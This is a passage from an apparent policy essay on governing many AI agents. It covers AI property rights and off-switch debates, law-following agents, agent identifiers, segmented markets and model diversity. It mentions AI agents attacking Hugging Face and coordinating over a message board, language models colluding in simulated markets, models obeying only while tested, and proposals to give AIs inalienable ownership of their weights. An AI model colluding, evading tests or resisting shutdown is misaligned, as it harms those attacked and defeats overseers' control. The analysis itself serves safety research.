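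The game has only two players, "humans" and "AIs". Salib and Goldstein justify this by arguing that copies with identical goals may act as one. But the model therefore can't represent a minority of AI systems that attack while the rest prefer to trade. *The case for AI property rights* suggests that the rest might help stop the attackers. AI systems that own property have reason to defend property law, because whoever robs humans today may rob them next. Citizens in Weingast's model defend each other for the same reason, but only if they think they could be victims themselves. AI systems that could rob humans without putting their own property at risk would not have this reason to defend property law.

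Another worry is that rights would make it illegal to shut an AI down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict and courts balance them, and adds that a dangerous AI may cooperate less if people can delete it at will. That may be a good answer for a planned retirement, but the attack on Hugging Face was over in days, so in a case like that a court would have to allow the shutdown first and hold a hearing later. *Against Coercion* (2026) would make this problem harder by giving an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computers it needs to exist. It leaves open how to count agents that can copy themselves. Barnett (2024), in a post also called *AI Rights for Human Safety*, asks whether both AIs should be liable if one creates the other and the second commits a crime.

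### Agents that refuse illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to do anything illegal for them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law of agency, which assumes that people who act for others still have their own duty to obey the law. For example, a bookkeeper who falsifies accounts on his employer's orders has still broken the law. Without that duty, an employer could profit from crimes by having someone else commit them.

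This proposal also aims to make rule-breakers rare, but through the agent's character rather than its finances. It doesn't require giving AI systems any rights. If the training worked, a leader who replaced his soldiers and officials with copies of the model would still face refusals.

Existing law may be a poor guide for agents, however. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legislators didn't write it with billions of AI agents in mind, and that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a million agents requesting documents from a government office at once could shut the office down without breaking any law. Many crimes also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to an AI system.

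O'Keefe and his co-authors would start with the core of criminal and constitutional law, and with the highest-stakes uses, such as government. They also note that current models can read laws written in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate them into code. Their approach is reasonable for theft or an order to arrest the opposition, but it leaves out harms that no law covers yet, for which legislators would have to write new rules.

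Verifying that an agent is disposed to obey the law is harder, because a model that detects a test may obey only while it is being checked.

### Identifiers and registers

*IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for AI instances, similar to aircraft registration numbers. Investigators can use a registration number to trace an aircraft, find out who maintained it and warn the owners of others of the same type. The company running an AI agent would give it an identifier linked to information such as which model it uses, its safety certificates and whom to contact if it goes wrong. A bank could check the identifier before accepting a payment, and would know where to complain if the payment turned out to be fraudulent.

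In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and different co-authors propose other shared systems that work outside the agent. Some would tie an agent's actions to a person or company, while others would collect incident reports or undo an agent's actions, much as a bank reverses a mistaken transfer.

All of this is meant to make rule-breakers detectable. The reputation model from the section on traders gives a rough idea of how widely people would have to use identifiers. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, traders do better by being honest if more than one in five partners know a cheat's record. Suppose that victims report half of all cheating and that the reports always reach later partners who check. If partners check identifiers in 60 percent of their dealings, they recognise a known cheat 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent of the time, which is above the one-in-five threshold. If they check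 in only 30 percent, they recognise a known cheat 15 percent of the time, and traders do better by cheating.

Criminals could run an open-weight model without an identifier or invent a false one. Banks and shops can refuse agents that don't have a valid identifier, so an agent would need one to do business with them even if no law required it. But refusing agents doesn't stop those that break in without asking for access. An identifier would have done little to keep the July agents out of Hugging Face, though it might have helped the company find out sooner whose they were.

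The economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh ask in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) what institutions markets would need if AI agents took part in them. Human markets depend on identity, registration and records. For example, a company has to register before it can do business under its own name, so a customer knows whom to sue. A register of AI agents could give customers the same information. Courts could encourage operators to register their agents by refusing to enforce contracts made by unregistered ones.

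A government office can't process agents one by one when a company may launch tens of thousands for a single test. It could instead register the operators and require each one to issue identifiers to its agents and keep records of them, but operators would then control records that might be used as evidence against them. The office would also have to check that operators were real people or companies, or one attacker could register as a hundred operators.

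### Limits on markets and communication

Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that human-level ability may first appear in a group of agents with different skills, and that testing each agent separately would miss it. They propose that agents trade and work together inside controlled markets with limited links to the rest of the economy. These markets would have reputation systems, records that auditors could inspect, and circuit breakers that halt activity when something goes wrong, as stock exchanges do in a crash. Tomašev and another group of coauthors set out the economics in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025).

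The aim is to keep rule-breakers *uncoordinated*, and to stop weak agents from adding up to a strong one. Dividing a population can greatly reduce the number of possible contacts. Among 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in July, there are

1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400

possible pairs. If a company splits them into 40 groups of 30, only 17,400 pairs can communicate, or about 2.4 percent.

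But one shared place to leave messages would reconnect them all, as the message board did in July. Companies also have a commercial reason to weaken the barriers, since an agent that can't reach customers or suppliers isn't worth much. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some markets will have to be partly open, and rely on several safeguards in case one fails. A circuit breaker could still limit the damage from a leak if it worked quickly and the agents couldn't disable it.

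Market rules matter even when nobody breaks them. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market where AI agents bought from other AI agents, buyers strongly favoured the first offer they received, so answering quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. A rule requiring buyers to wait for several offers might fix this more easily than retraining every model.

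### Requiring different models

A regulator could also limit how much of an important service runs on any one model. If that model's agents misbehaved, agents running on other models could keep the service going and help stop them. Agents running on different models should also be less able to coordinate without communicating.

The cost, as the example of ten models showed, is a greater chance that at least one of them is bad. Splitting the work of testing among ten models might make each one less safe as well. Suppose that this doubles each model's risk from 1 to 2 percent. If the models fail independently, the chance that at least one is bad is

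1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

but the chance that four or more are bad, enough to exceed the one-third limit in the Byzantine generals problem, is only about 3 in 100,000. So diversity is a good idea where rule-breakers need a large share of the agents to do serious harm, as in a vote or a coup. Where a single bad model could cause a disaster by itself, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, it is safer to have fewer models and test each one thoroughly.

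Models from different companies also share many faults, so a rule based only on the number of suppliers could give a false sense of safety. A regulator would do better to test how often the models fail in the same situations.

### Tests on simulated agents

*Institutional AI* (2026) tested whether enforcement can stop language models from colluding. The models ran competing firms in a simulated market and decided how much to produce, which let them raise profits by holding back supply or dividing the market between them. The researchers compared three arrangements, with 90 runs of each across six combinations of models:

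- In the first, there was no rule against collusion.
- In the second, the models' instructions included a written ban on it.
- In the third, a public rulebook listed offences, penalties and ways to return to good standing, and a program looked for signs of collusion and imposed the penalties automatically.

Severe collusion occurred in 45 runs (50 percent) without a rule and 5 runs (5.6 percent) with automatic enforcement. The written ban made no reliable difference.

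This result suggests that outside enforcement restrains agents better than a sentence in the prompt does. It isn't a fair test of law-following AI, which would rely on training. The enforcer's job was also easy because it could see the whole market, nobody could bribe or hack it, and its penalties reduced the profits the models were trying to earn. Automatic enforcement removes the need for volunteers to punish others at their own expense, as the models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* had to, but somebody has to control the enforcer.

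### What governments and companies have adopted

No major legal system lets an AI own property or make contracts in its own name. Two American states, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

The proposal for law-following AI has come closer to adoption. OpenAI's published rules require its models to comply with applicable laws. The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies to consider when assessing a model's risks. Neither document guarantees that a model will obey the law.

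Identifiers are spreading mainly because businesses want them. In October 2025, Visa introduced a protocol that lets shopping agents sign their requests, so merchants can tell the agents from malicious bots. The protocol covers only purchases, and it isn't a public register.

Limits on communication are mostly up to each developer, and OpenAI's failed in July. No law anywhere seems to require model diversity. The closest rule may be the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 and requires banks and other financial firms to consider the risk of depending too heavily on one technology supplier.

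| Proposal | Rare | Individually weak | Detectable | Uncoordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, property and tort rights | Main aim: honest trade pays better than crime | Required, not provided | Only if reporting duties come with the rights | Coordinated copies could defeat it |
| Law-following AI | Main aim: agents refuse illegal acts | No effect | No direct effect | Agents should refuse to join illegal plans |
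| Identifiers and registration | Some deterrence | No effect | Main aim: links acts to an operator | Can reveal who works together |
| Limits on markets and communication | No direct effect | Stops weak agents from combining their abilities | Easier to monitor | Main aim, but one leak can defeat it |
| Model diversity | Fewer go bad at once, but a bad model is more likely | Limits each model's share of power | One model may notice another's faults | Makes silent coordination harder |
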